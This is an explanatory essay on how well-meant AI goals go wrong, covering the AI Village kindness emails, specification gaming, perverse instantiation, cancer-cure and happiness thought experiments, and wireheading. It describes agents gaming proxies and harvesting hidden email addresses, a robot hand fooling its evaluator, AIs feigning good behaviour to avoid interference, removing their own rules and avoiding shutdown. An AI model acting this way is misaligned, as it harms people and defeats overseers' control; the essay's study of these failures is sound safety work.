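# Giving an AI a well-meant goal: curing cancer, human happiness and the values left out

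## What it means to give an AI a goal

Giving an AI a goal means giving it a standard for ranking its possible actions. A short phrase such as "cure cancer" or "make people happy" leaves out most of what people care about, so an action that nobody wanted can rank highest even when the goal sounds wholly good. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have written about this problem since at least 1960. For most of that time they argued from folk tales and thought experiments, but systems now in use provide real examples, many of them minor.

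In AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, several language models work in public on a goal that the organisers choose, each with its own computer and email account. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten of these agents to do acts of kindness, as many and as wonderful as they could, by the end of the week. An act would count only once the recipient had confirmed appreciating it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. They tracked their acts in spreadsheets and verified each one by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checking the Sent folder. By Christmas Day their count had reached 157. AI Digest's day-by-day account mentions one confirmed warm reply, from someone who runs a chair-caning business. A language model wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that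 it might contain mistakes.

Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, received one of the emails. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the agents' logs to reconstruct how it was sent. An agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, wrote the message over several short sessions, and recorded the act as complete when its Sent folder went from 58 messages to 59. Pike wrote publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." The organisers then told the agents not to contact anyone who had not written to them first.

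Nobody meant any harm, and not much harm came of it. The case is useful because its parts are easy to see.

### Objectives, optimisers and proxies

An *objective* is what people build, train or tell a system to bring about, and it ranks the system's options. An *optimiser* is a system that searches possible actions for those that score highest on its objective. If U(a) is the score of action a, the optimiser looks for the a that makes U(a) largest. Anything that U does not mention has no influence on the choice. If U counts thank-you messages, 157 messages score 157 points and ten favours that ten people wanted score only ten, whether the recipients of the messages are touched or furious. Their wish to be left alone is an *unmentioned value*, something people care about that the written objective does not refer to. The optimiser will give up any amount of an unmentioned value for one more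 point, even if it has no hostility to that value.

*Optimisation pressure* is how widely and how hard an optimiser searches for high-scoring options. A light search finds the obvious options, and when the goal is to be kind, those mostly are kind. A harder search found the ".patch" trick, which reveals addresses that people have hidden on their profiles. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that when the description of a task is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer intended, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to the intention. So a goal that was safe for last year's system may be a bad one for a more capable system this year, even if the wording is the same.

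Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use the term "optimization power" for the capacity to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. They prefer it to "intelligence" because people associate intelligence with good character. A machine with great optimization power and the goal of making paperclips will be very good at making paperclips, but it won't necessarily be honest or ever decide it has made enough.

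A *proxy* is a simpler or more measurable objective that stands in for what is really wanted. Messages sent was a poor proxy for kindness. The organisers' own condition, confirmed appreciation, was a better one, but it was still a proxy because people sometimes say thank you out of politeness. A *terminal value* is something wanted for its own sake. If someone buys a train ticket to visit a friend, and wants the friend's company for no further reason, only the company is a terminal value. Written goals tend to name a means, like the ticket, rather than a terminal value.

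### Four ways a goal reaches a machine

People can give an AI a goal as a formula, a reward signal, a concept learned from labelled examples, or an instruction in ordinary language, and each of these methods goes wrong in a different way.

The oldest way to give an AI a goal is to write it as a formula. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described how the simplest game-playing programs of the day did this. The programmer assigns numerical weights to pieces won or lost, their mobility and so on, and the machine plays the move with the highest total. Anyone can read such an objective and argue with it. But many things people want have no known formula. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants to write happiness into code. No computer language has "happiness" as a built-in term. Defining it through other human words, such as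 enjoyment of one's potential, only postpones the problem, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and memory addresses.

In reinforcement learning, the designer uses a reward signal to score what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer doesn't have to know how to do the task, only how to score it, but scoring it well is hard. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot flipped the block upside down. A sufficient reward would also have required the red block to be upright, with its bottom face lined up with the top of the blue block. In a boat-racing game, designers tried to encourage the system by adding a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went round in circles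 hitting the same ones. In both cases the reward followed a hand-written rule, but the system learned about that rule only through the scores it got.

People can often recognize a good result even when nobody can write a rule for it. They can then label examples, for instance by marking which of two answers is better, and train a model to predict the labels. The model then scores new cases, and whatever it has learned, including its mistakes, becomes the objective. In one case, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. A learned objective can cover qualities such as tact or clarity that no formula captures, but nobody can read it to see what it contains.

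An instruction is a sentence or a page of ordinary language. In the *“Society of Mind” version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, “True Names”*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing out procedures and would instead express their intentions in words, gestures or examples to large programs able to understand them. The AI Village message was an instruction of this kind. It could be short because a language model contains a great deal of knowledge about what people mean, but the model may not always apply that knowledge. Once people had complained, the same agents wrote a field guide to "consent-centric kindness" within about a day, so they almost certainly had the concept on the Monday.

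Today's language models get their objectives in all of these ways at once. After learning from text, a model goes through post-training, in which developers shape its behaviour largely with rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists the main sources of reward:

- human feedback, which usually means a concept learned from people's preferences
- automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution
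- rubrics, meaning written criteria that another language model applies to each answer before the results go into a single number

*What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to use automatic checks wherever they can, because a system in training finds flaws more easily in a learned reward model than in an automatic check. But it acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked automatically. Well-meant goals usually can't be either, since a program can test whether code runs but not whether an email was kind.

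Some developers combine several sources of reward. The method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses fixed rules to combine rubric scores, a global score and code that checks surface features such as length and formatting, with no special provision for cases where the scores badly disagree. Training can also draw on ordinary language. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude models, a document about values and priorities, directly in training, for example to rank responses. Developers still write formulas by hand for the automatic checks and for the weights used to add up the scores. A user who then types "do acts of kindness" is adding an instruction to a system already shaped by this training, most of which the user cannot see.

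### From Midas to perverse instantiation

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and drink turned to gold too. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, treated stories like this as a serious guide to automation. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. Wiener also gave his own examples. A bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. If the rules for victory in a war game did not match what the country wanted, a machine that had learned strategy from the game could win on points while the country was lost.

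Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the goal they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". A slow machine with a bad purpose is only a nuisance, because somebody can switch it off. The kindness campaign lasted four days, which gave people enough time to step in.

Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that it is risky to let a servant, human or program, choose how to carry out a task, and that the risk grows with the range of methods the servant may use. This is close to the point about optimisation pressure. He also thought people deceive themselves when they believe they know what they want and merely can't express it, because nobody has a single, consistent set of wishes. If he was right, even a perfect record of a person's wishes would leave part of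 the problem unsolved.

Bostrom gave the failure its usual name, *perverse instantiation*. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes a definition of it, in which an AI finds a way to meet its final goal as written that goes against what its programmers intended. Bostrom's best-known examples involve smiles and pleasure. According to a reading of Bostrom published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), careful programmers can miss such solutions because people have innate and learned filters that keep strange options from coming to mind, and a machine may lack those filters. Bostrom argues that the failure can occur even if the machine understands perfectly what people meant, because its final goal is what they wrote, and what they meant matters only as a means to that goal.

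Wolf-Brenner thinks the definition of perverse instantiation is too broad. People use AI to find solutions they haven't thought of, so it makes little sense to say they intended a solution they were still looking for. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised its designers, but was it a perverse instantiation? Wolf-Brenner adds that if the goal was vague, whoever wrote it is at fault. A vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning their diet can't accuse the person who brings ham of violating their intentions.

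The objection about move 37 is fair, but the definition can be repaired. Wolf-Brenner hints at how by suggesting that people confuse "unintended" with "unanticipated". Nobody anticipated move 37, but it went against nothing that AlphaGo's designers cared about, whereas the designers of the Lego task would have rejected the flipped block on sight. So a rough test is whether the people who set the goal would accept the result as what they wanted after seeing it and how it came about. The test is only rough, and Krakovna and colleagues, who place the flipped block and move 37 on one spectrum, say that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. In the sandwich example, the vegetarian is still left without lunch, even though Wolf-Brenner may well be right about the blame.

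### Two neighbouring problems

In all of this, the person setting the goal means well and the system pursues the objective it has. Two other problems look similar from the outside but need different remedies.

A system may pursue something other than its objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a second bot showed it the way, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it skilfully, even though it could observe its reward falling further and further below zero. The reward was already correct, so rewording it would not have helped. More varied training can help. In another experiment, an agent trained only on short episodes full of monsters kept collecting shields after the monsters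 were gone, when it should have switched to collecting apples. Training on longer episodes fixed this. More varied training would do little for the boat going round in circles, because its reward favoured circling.

The person giving the goal may instead mean harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to do damage, against the developer's wishes. It proposes defences such as training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for bad actors, and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, none of which would stop a user with a kind request.

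The AI Village agents were to some extent pursuing an objective of their own making when they sent the emails, because the organisers had asked for confirmed appreciation and the agents counted messages sent. Following the written goal might not have improved matters much, though. The goal was still to perform as many acts as possible, and it didn't account for people who would rather not hear from a stranger's software. Agents that followed it could easily have sent the same emails, then emailed the recipients again to ask whether they had appreciated them.

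## Writing down a practical goal: curing cancer

Curing cancer is probably the goal people most often name as an example of what AI should do. According to *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, executives of AI companies commonly promise that superintelligent AI will achieve it. The episode's guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, argues that the promise is false. The need for a cure is real whether or not she is right. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, estimates in *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026) that 20.6 million people developed cancer in 2024 and 9.8 million died of it. The agency expects 34.4 million new cases a year by 2050.

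"Cure cancer" is not yet an objective, because it doesn't rank one plan above another. Somebody first has to decide what to count.

### Four ways to write the goal

The simplest way to write the goal is to minimize the number of future cancer cases. The best-scoring plan then leaves no people, since only living people can get cancer. Milder plans also score well for bad reasons. Cancer becomes more likely with age, as Gresham College's *The Evolution of Cancer Therapy* (2022) explains, so a population that dies at fifty has fewer cases than one that lives to ninety. If the count comes from official records, leaving cases unrecorded lowers it too. Only one country in three reports high-quality data on new cases, according to UICC's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026).

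Counting cancer deaths instead would give credit for treatment and direct effort to different places. Europe has about 9% of the world's people and 21% of its cancer cases, according to WHO and IARC's *WHO calls for urgent action* (2026). Many African countries have lower rates of cancer but disproportionately many deaths from it. About 42% of women with breast cancer in low-income countries survive for five years, against 87% in high-income countries, so an AI with the goal of reducing deaths could do a lot of useful work there. But deaths from other causes wouldn't count, so the AI could also bring the total close to zero by giving each patient a painless poison at diagnosis.

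An objective that counts patients cured rules out that plan, because a dead patient can't be cured. But every cure needs a patient, and there are only about 20 million new ones a year. An optimiser can raise its count by causing cancers, choosing the kinds easiest to treat, and curing the same person over and over. Changing the count to a percentage doesn't help, because adding easy cases raises the percentage too.

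Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, starts from a more careful version of the goal, asking the AI to find a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. A medical researcher might write something similar. Soares notes that even this is hard to specify, and cancer treatment shows why. A single surviving cancer cell can bring the disease back, but exposing large regions of the body to radiation or toxic drugs is very dangerous, as Gresham College explains. Read strictly, "without harming the human" would rule out most current treatments.

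Even if somebody solved that problem, the objective would still permit the AI to steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnap people as test subjects. The wording protects the patient who eventually receives the treatment, but not the people the AI experiments on or anyone who was using the land and electricity the AI takes.

### The calculation

This example compares two plans over fifty years, with the objective of having the fewest future cancer cases. The starting figure of 20.6 million cases a year comes from IARC and stays constant to keep the sums simple. Every other number is invented.

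One plan is a research programme that achieves nothing for ten years and then has an 80% chance of preventing nine-tenths of all later cases. The other plan is to kill everyone, which takes a year and has a 90% chance of working. If either plan fails, cases continue at the present rate.

| Plan | Cases if it works | Cases if it fails | Chance that it works | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
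| Research programme | 288 million | 1,030 million | 80% | 437 million |
| Killing everyone | 21 million | 1,030 million | 90% | 122 million |

Killing everyone leads to about 315 million fewer cancer cases than research does. The table omits the roughly eight billion deaths because the objective doesn't refer to them. Even a research programme that was certain to end all cancer would have to do it in less than six years to result in fewer cases than killing everyone.

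The result depends on the invented 90%. If the chance of killing everyone falls below about 59%, the research programme scores better, and an AI with the same objective will do cancer research. *Superintelligence FAQ* (Alexander, 2016), a layman's introduction to the risks of very capable AI, makes a similar point without the numbers. If an AI about as able as a person is asked to cure cancer, it has no better options than a person does, such as becoming a doctor or going into pharmaceutical research. So watching it do good research would not show that the objective was safe to give to a more capable system.

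### Patching the goal

The natural response is to add a condition.

**"Without killing anyone"** rules out the plan that won above, but the AI can still prevent births. This avoids relatively few cases over fifty years, because most of the people who will fall ill in that time are already alive. It still avoids some, so the best plan is now the research programme plus a halt to births. The AI can also let people die. Cardiovascular disease kills more people than cancer does. If the AI quietly withheld treatment for it, fewer people would reach the ages at which cancer is common, and the AI would, in one ordinary sense, have killed nobody.

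Alexander considers tightening the wording to cover this with the phrase "without causing any humans to die", but finds that it may forbid the real cure. If a cure saves a million people, one of them will probably go on to murder someone, and the cure will have been one of the causes of the death.

Once the goal includes **"without preventing births"**, the AI can't reduce cancer by shrinking the population or shortening lives, so it has to change how people live. WHO and IARC link nearly four in ten cancer cases, around eight million a year, to preventable causes, including infections, tobacco, alcohol, high body mass and too little exercise. An AI could prevent many of these cases by confiscating cigarettes and alcohol, rationing food and forcing everyone to exercise. It could also remove breasts, prostates and colons from healthy people before any tumour appeared. Several of these plans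 are exaggerated versions of sensible public health policy, so it isn't obvious where a rule should draw the line.

**"With consent"** rules out the guards and the compulsory surgery, but it doesn't specify how the AI gets the consent. The AI could mislead people about their risk, or buy up the food supply and offer meals in return for signatures. It could also change what people want. Russell (2019) points out in *Human Compatible* that bribing or threatening people is expensive and difficult for a computer, but changing their expectations and wishes is much easier for a machine that is in contact with them for hours every day and controls the information they see. In Russell's example, a machine with the goal of cutting energy use persuades people to have fewer children. The same campaign would reduce cancer cases. It is doubtful whether the earlier patch about births would cover this,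 because the AI would not have used force to stop anyone from having a child.

Alexander considers an AI told to cure cancer the way its programmer wants it cured. If the AI were very persuasive, changing what the programmer wants could be quicker than developing a medicine.

A consent rule can also be too strict. If everyone affected has to agree, a single objector can block a tobacco tax, and an unconscious patient can't consent to treatment.

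If the count is of recorded cases, at least one easy plan still meets all three conditions. The AI can persuade people not to get tested. New diagnoses then fall, even though the AI kills nobody, births continue and everyone has agreed.

### Why the next plan is often another bad one

A patch may not bring the AI any closer to the plan people had in mind. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why. If a system ranks plan X highest and somebody adds a penalty meant to exclude X, the next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty. Such a patch removes some plans without changing the order of the rest. In the worked example, the research programme still scores 437 million cases after every patch, so any higher-scoring plan that the patch doesn't exclude still ranks above it.

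Plans similar to a bad plan tend to score well for the same reason it does. If getting rid of people is an effective way to get rid of cancer, then getting rid of them slowly, indirectly or by their own choice will usually be fairly effective too. The more widely an optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find a gap that the author of the patch overlooked. Soares therefore thinks patching is a mistake even when nobody can think of a remaining gap, because the system is still searching for outcomes that people would regard as bad, and its designers are relying on it not to find any.

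An AI can try to get around the patch itself. In Alexander's version, an AI with a rule against killing compares two options. It can use medicines, with a 50% chance of curing cancer within five years, or it can delete the rule and launch nuclear missiles, with a 100% chance of ending cancer today. If the programmers forbid it to delete the rule, it can build a copy of itself that never had the rule. This part of the argument assumes that the rule is separate from the AI's objective. If killing lowered the AI's score on the objective, the AI would have no reason to remove the penalty, though it would still have a reason to look for harms that the penalty doesn't cover.

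This has happened with at least one real program. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave the example of Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote and which generated strategies for a naval wargame. The patches were changes to the game's rules, and several times Eurisko found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

The best plans are so extreme, rather than slightly off, because of a problem that the AI theorist Yudkowsky names in *Edge instantiation*. For many kinds of task, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of what is possible, where people see it as a very unnatural example of what they asked for, or no example at all. If an instruction were only ambiguous, an AI might pick a strange reading or a normal one, but searching for the highest score pushes it systematically towards the strange ones.

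In a simple model, let r be the share of the world's resources that goes to fighting cancer, leaving 1 − r for everything else. If the score S(r) rises whenever r rises, the best choice is r = 1, and everything else gets nothing. Diminishing returns don't change this. The billionth laboratory may prevent only one case of cancer in a century, but that still raises S more than spending the same resources on a school or a forest would. The AI would keep the farms that feed the laboratory staff, because closing them would lower S, but it would have no reason to keep farms that feed only other people.

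Soares compares this with linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a weighted sum within fixed limits. A theorem shows that the maximum lies at a corner of the permitted region (or along an edge between corners). Soares presents this as an analogy, and for most real objectives it is one. Soares quotes Russell for the general claim. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This doesn't always happen, because the AI has no reason to touch something that neither helps nor hinders its plan. But most things people care about take up land, energy, labour or time that could go into more laboratories.

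Yudkowsky also assumes that human values are complex. If they were simple, someone could write them down in full, and the most extreme solution would be the best one.

People also can't list the edges in advance, because they don't know all the ways a plan can vary. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) in which an algorithm was meant to design a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. Instead, it used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation with only the features people thought relevant, it would have had to build a real oscillator.

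### Three versions of the story

In the three best-known versions of the cancer example, things go wrong at different points, so the versions don't all support the same conclusion. Writers often retell the example as if there were only one version.

In Alexander's version, the AI balances three things: the least cancer, the quickest results and the highest probability of success. It breaks into a nuclear base and launches the missiles, which does well on all three. The problem is the outcome itself. The objective measures the amount of cancer in the world, and there is no cancer if nothing is alive. This version is the easiest to remember and also the easiest to dismiss, because nobody would call the result a cure.

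Russell asks for an actual cure, as quickly as possible, because somebody dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds (about every 3.2 on IARC's newer figures). Within hours the AI has read the whole biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour to test the compounds on. The AI does seem likely to find a cure this way, and presumably many people would survive to receive it. The harm comes from the method, which the AI chooses because it was asked for speed. Russell tells the story in a few lines, partly as a joke, and doesn't show that this method would be the fastest. An AI able to organise billions of simultaneous drug trials might well have quicker ways to test a compound. But the example works as long as some harmful method is faster than the harmless ones, which is easy to believe because ethical rules deliberately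 slow medical trials down.

Soares's version is the least dramatic and the hardest to answer, because the objective already covers the obvious requirements by specifying a process and forbidding harm to the patient. The AI's side effects and use of resources still harm everyone else. To fix the objective, its author would have to add protections for the biosphere, other people's property and the freedom of potential test subjects, and then for anything else a large research effort might use up.

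### A narrow goal with unrestricted means

The goal of curing cancer has two features that are less protective than they seem: it concerns one group of diseases, and we can imagine the work being finished. These features make it look like a modest request compared with "make people happy".

The goal measures only cancer, but almost anything a person or a government can do could affect cancer. A charity that funds a cancer laboratory doesn't have to forbid kidnapping in the grant, because the laboratory already has to pay for its electricity, obey the criminal law and send its trials to an ethics committee. These requirements cover most of what the goal leaves out, but they depend on the laboratory being unable to ignore them. An AI that could get round them would be left with only the written goal.

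Giving a goal an end point removes some dangers. Alexander distinguishes closed-ended goals, such as finding the first hundred digits of pi, from open-ended ones, such as finding as many digits as possible within a year, and expects disasters mainly from the open-ended kind. "Fewest cases" is open-ended, while "discover a process" is closed-ended. Yudkowsky argues that an end point is not enough. Suppose an AI has to fill a cauldron, and scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. After adding four buckets, the AI might be 99.9% sure of success. It can raise this to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something removes the water, so the more extreme plan has the higher expected score. An AI that had found a cancer treatment could likewise keep running trials on more subjects to make sure that the treatment worked.

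Russell adds that almost any definite goal, including curing cancer, gives a machine reasons to gather money, computing power and knowledge, and to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the job if it is off. The argument applies only to a system that plans well enough to recognise these reasons and pursues its objective without other restraints. Designers have tried to add such restraints by penalising side effects or limiting the task. Some people reply that a capable AI would know what "cure cancer" meant.

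Patching a goal with extra rules sometimes works. Russell describes a self-driving car ordered to reach the airport as fast as possible. It takes the order literally and drives at 180 miles an hour. Given a rule about the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. After enough further rules, it drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Patching works here because driving has local effects, and because engineers can find the failures in simulators or on test drives with a professional ready to take over. The designers of a superintelligent system with worldwide effects would have no simulator for it and no second attempt. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, compares their position with that of someone who is granted three wishes by a genie and always uses the third to undo the first two. A person who started Russell's cancer trials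 would need to undo them within weeks.

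## Writing down a goal about people: making them happy

Doctors can usually agree on whether someone has cancer, but there is no comparable test for happiness, so anyone who wants an AI to make people happy has to choose a proxy. The usual candidates are smiles and tone of voice, pleasure in the brain, satisfied desires, the absence of suffering, and people's own reports about their lives. Each of these correlates fairly well with happiness in ordinary life, where nobody is trying to maximize it.

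Someone also has to add up the measurements. AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook section on AI systems meant to improve wellbeing, cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. Eight billion such lives would contain four billion billion moments. Whoever writes the goal has to decide how to weigh an unpleasant hour of studying today against a better job in ten years, and how much to count people not yet born.

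### Smiles and voices

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in a 2001 journal article that designers give machines an emotion, "unconditional love for all humans", instead of rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which he considered irreparably ambiguous. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever a machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it.

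In 2006 Yudkowsky quoted this proposal in a draft book chapter and asked whether a superintelligence built this way would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". If a machine learns about happiness from faces, its objective may give a high score to anything that looks like a smile. A microscopic smiley face takes far less matter and energy to make than a happy person, so a powerful enough optimiser would make as many of these faces as it could.

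In the email thread *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had gone straight from the proposal to a story about a failed army neural network, a technique Hibbard had never suggested. He also complained that Yudkowsky had criticised an idea Hibbard had since revised, and had assumed an absurdly poor implementation. Hibbard argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and it would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys.

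The revised proposal, from 2004, drops the hard-wiring. One set of learning processes keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and agreement from the humans it currently recognises reinforces its judgements. Other processes learn how to behave, and the happiness that the first set detects reinforces their behaviour.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the same thread, saw no relevant difference between the two versions. He thought that calling the machine "fooled" meant judging it by what its programmers intended. No separate AI reviews the code and returns it if the code is wrong, because "The AI *is* the code". He also thought training couldn't be relied on to remove the error. A young AI can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get to mark one as a mistake. Once it can make them, a galaxy of tiny smiles far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

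In a longer reply on 15 June, Hibbard argued that people constantly rely on each other to classify things in roughly the same way, and that they agree nearly unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human. If an AI's learning is reinforced by agreement with people, he reasoned, a sufficiently intelligent one will learn to classify as they do. He thought it inconsistent to imagine a system intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a person from a smiley. But he disowned the hard-wiring, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article.

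Hibbard also offered what he considered a fairer test case: an AI that models what makes each person happy in the long run, averages people's happiness instead of adding it up, gives extra weight to unhappiness, and counts the dead as maximally unhappy so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people. Suppose happiness runs from −10 to 10, nine people are at 5 and one is at −8. Leaving the extra weight aside, the average is 3.7. Killing the unhappy person would raise it to 5, but if the dead person still counts, at −10, it falls to 3.5. The condition therefore removes the motive to kill, but it also gives the AI a reason to discourage births, because every newborn eventually becomes another −10 unless the AI can keep people alive for ever. Instead of going through the list, Yudkowsky compared it to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

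### What the labels leave open

Yudkowsky set out the full argument in *Magical Categories* (2008), which begins with the army story. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

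Yudkowsky calls this a parable that may or may not be true, and it probably isn't. The version Muehlhauser and Helm quote swaps the sunshine and the clouds. But the argument doesn't depend on the story, because two small sets of data are enough to make it.

Suppose the AI's training data consist of three smiles labelled positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. Later, as a superintelligence, the AI meets another smile, two more frowns, two more cats, two galaxies, two tiny factories and two molecular smiley faces. The table shows two concepts it might have learned.

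| Items | Trainer's label | "Smile on a human face" | "Anything smile-shaped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, boat, car | negative | negative | negative |
| New smile | none | positive | positive |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | none | negative | positive |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 factories | none | negative | negative |

Both concepts fit every label the trainer gave. Many others do too, since the old labels are compatible with all 2,048 ways to sort the eleven new items. More examples help less than one might expect. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. If a concept is any rule that marks each image as positive or negative, each labelled image eliminates only half of the remaining concepts. The trainer would have to label every possible image to narrow them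 to one this way.

Real systems learn from far fewer examples because they have an *inductive bias*, a tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. Whether the AI counts the molecular smileys therefore depends on how it learns, and whether it should count them depends on what people want, neither of which can be found in the photographs. A superintelligence can easily tell a molecular smiley from a human face, just as anyone can tell two photographs apart by comparing pixels, but Hibbard's argument also requires the AI to put them in different categories. In the emails he accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize".

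According to Yudkowsky, people underestimate this problem because they don't notice how much of their own judgement goes into drawing a boundary. Somebody who sorts pictures of ancient Greeks into living and dead never has to think about life support, so an AI can't learn from those pictures what to do about Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage who was still breathing. People settle such a case by moral argument, and they can't label it in advance if it hasn't occurred to them. Yudkowsky uses the term "magical category" for a simple word that is supposed to convey all this judgement to an AI.

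*Magical Categories* also supposes that the AI has a perfect recogniser, one that agrees with Hibbard about every human facial expression. Such an AI would behave well while it was weak, since it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Later it could take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. A reader of the paper added that a few programmers' smiles would be negligible compared with the number available later, so an AI that understood this would behave well early on mainly to keep its programmers from interfering. Under the 2004 revision, human agreement would reinforce the AI. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

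Hibbard's appeal to human agreement has held up rather well for ordinary cases. The AI Safety Book section describes a model trained on people's ratings of short written scenarios, which can then score new ones. The model gives −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger, a "challenge" that Amazon's Alexa once suggested to a ten-year-old girl who had asked for one. In a case where a train is about to hit three people, the model gives −4.6 to pulling a lever so that the train hits only one, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone. A present-day language model would also be unlikely to mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person.

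An optimiser's search isn't confined to ordinary cases, and one serious mistake in the learned concept may be enough for the goal to go wrong. The 2004 revision adds a circularity, since the people whose agreement corrects the recogniser are the ones it currently recognises as people. If it starts to count something that isn't a person, that thing's agreement also helps correct the recogniser. The wired faces involve no recognition mistake, because each is a human face with a smile. Hibbard's later versions partly avoid this problem by aiming at long-term happiness instead of expressions, but then whoever writes the goal needs some other way to measure happiness.

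### Pleasure in the brain

The goal could instead measure pleasure in the brain. The AI would then have no reason to fix anyone's face in a smile, but it would have a reason to stimulate the brain directly. This is *wireheading* in the human sense, named after the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. The idea goes back to an accident in a laboratory at McGill University in the early 1950s.

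James Olds was trying to stimulate part of a rat's midbrain involved in controlling sleep, but one electrode missed its target. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints his account. Each time the rat went to corner A of a large box, Olds gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back. At first he took this for curiosity. By the next day he could steer the rat almost anywhere in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction with a shock. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. He gave it a shock halfway down the right arm, and it stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

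Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student who had taught him how to implant electrodes, reported a more systematic test in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, they used fifteen male rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. Each rat could press a lever that sent a current of between half a volt and five volts through its electrode. On each day of testing the current was available for three hours and then off for thirty minutes. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. These are the results for some of the sites:

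| Site of the electrode | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

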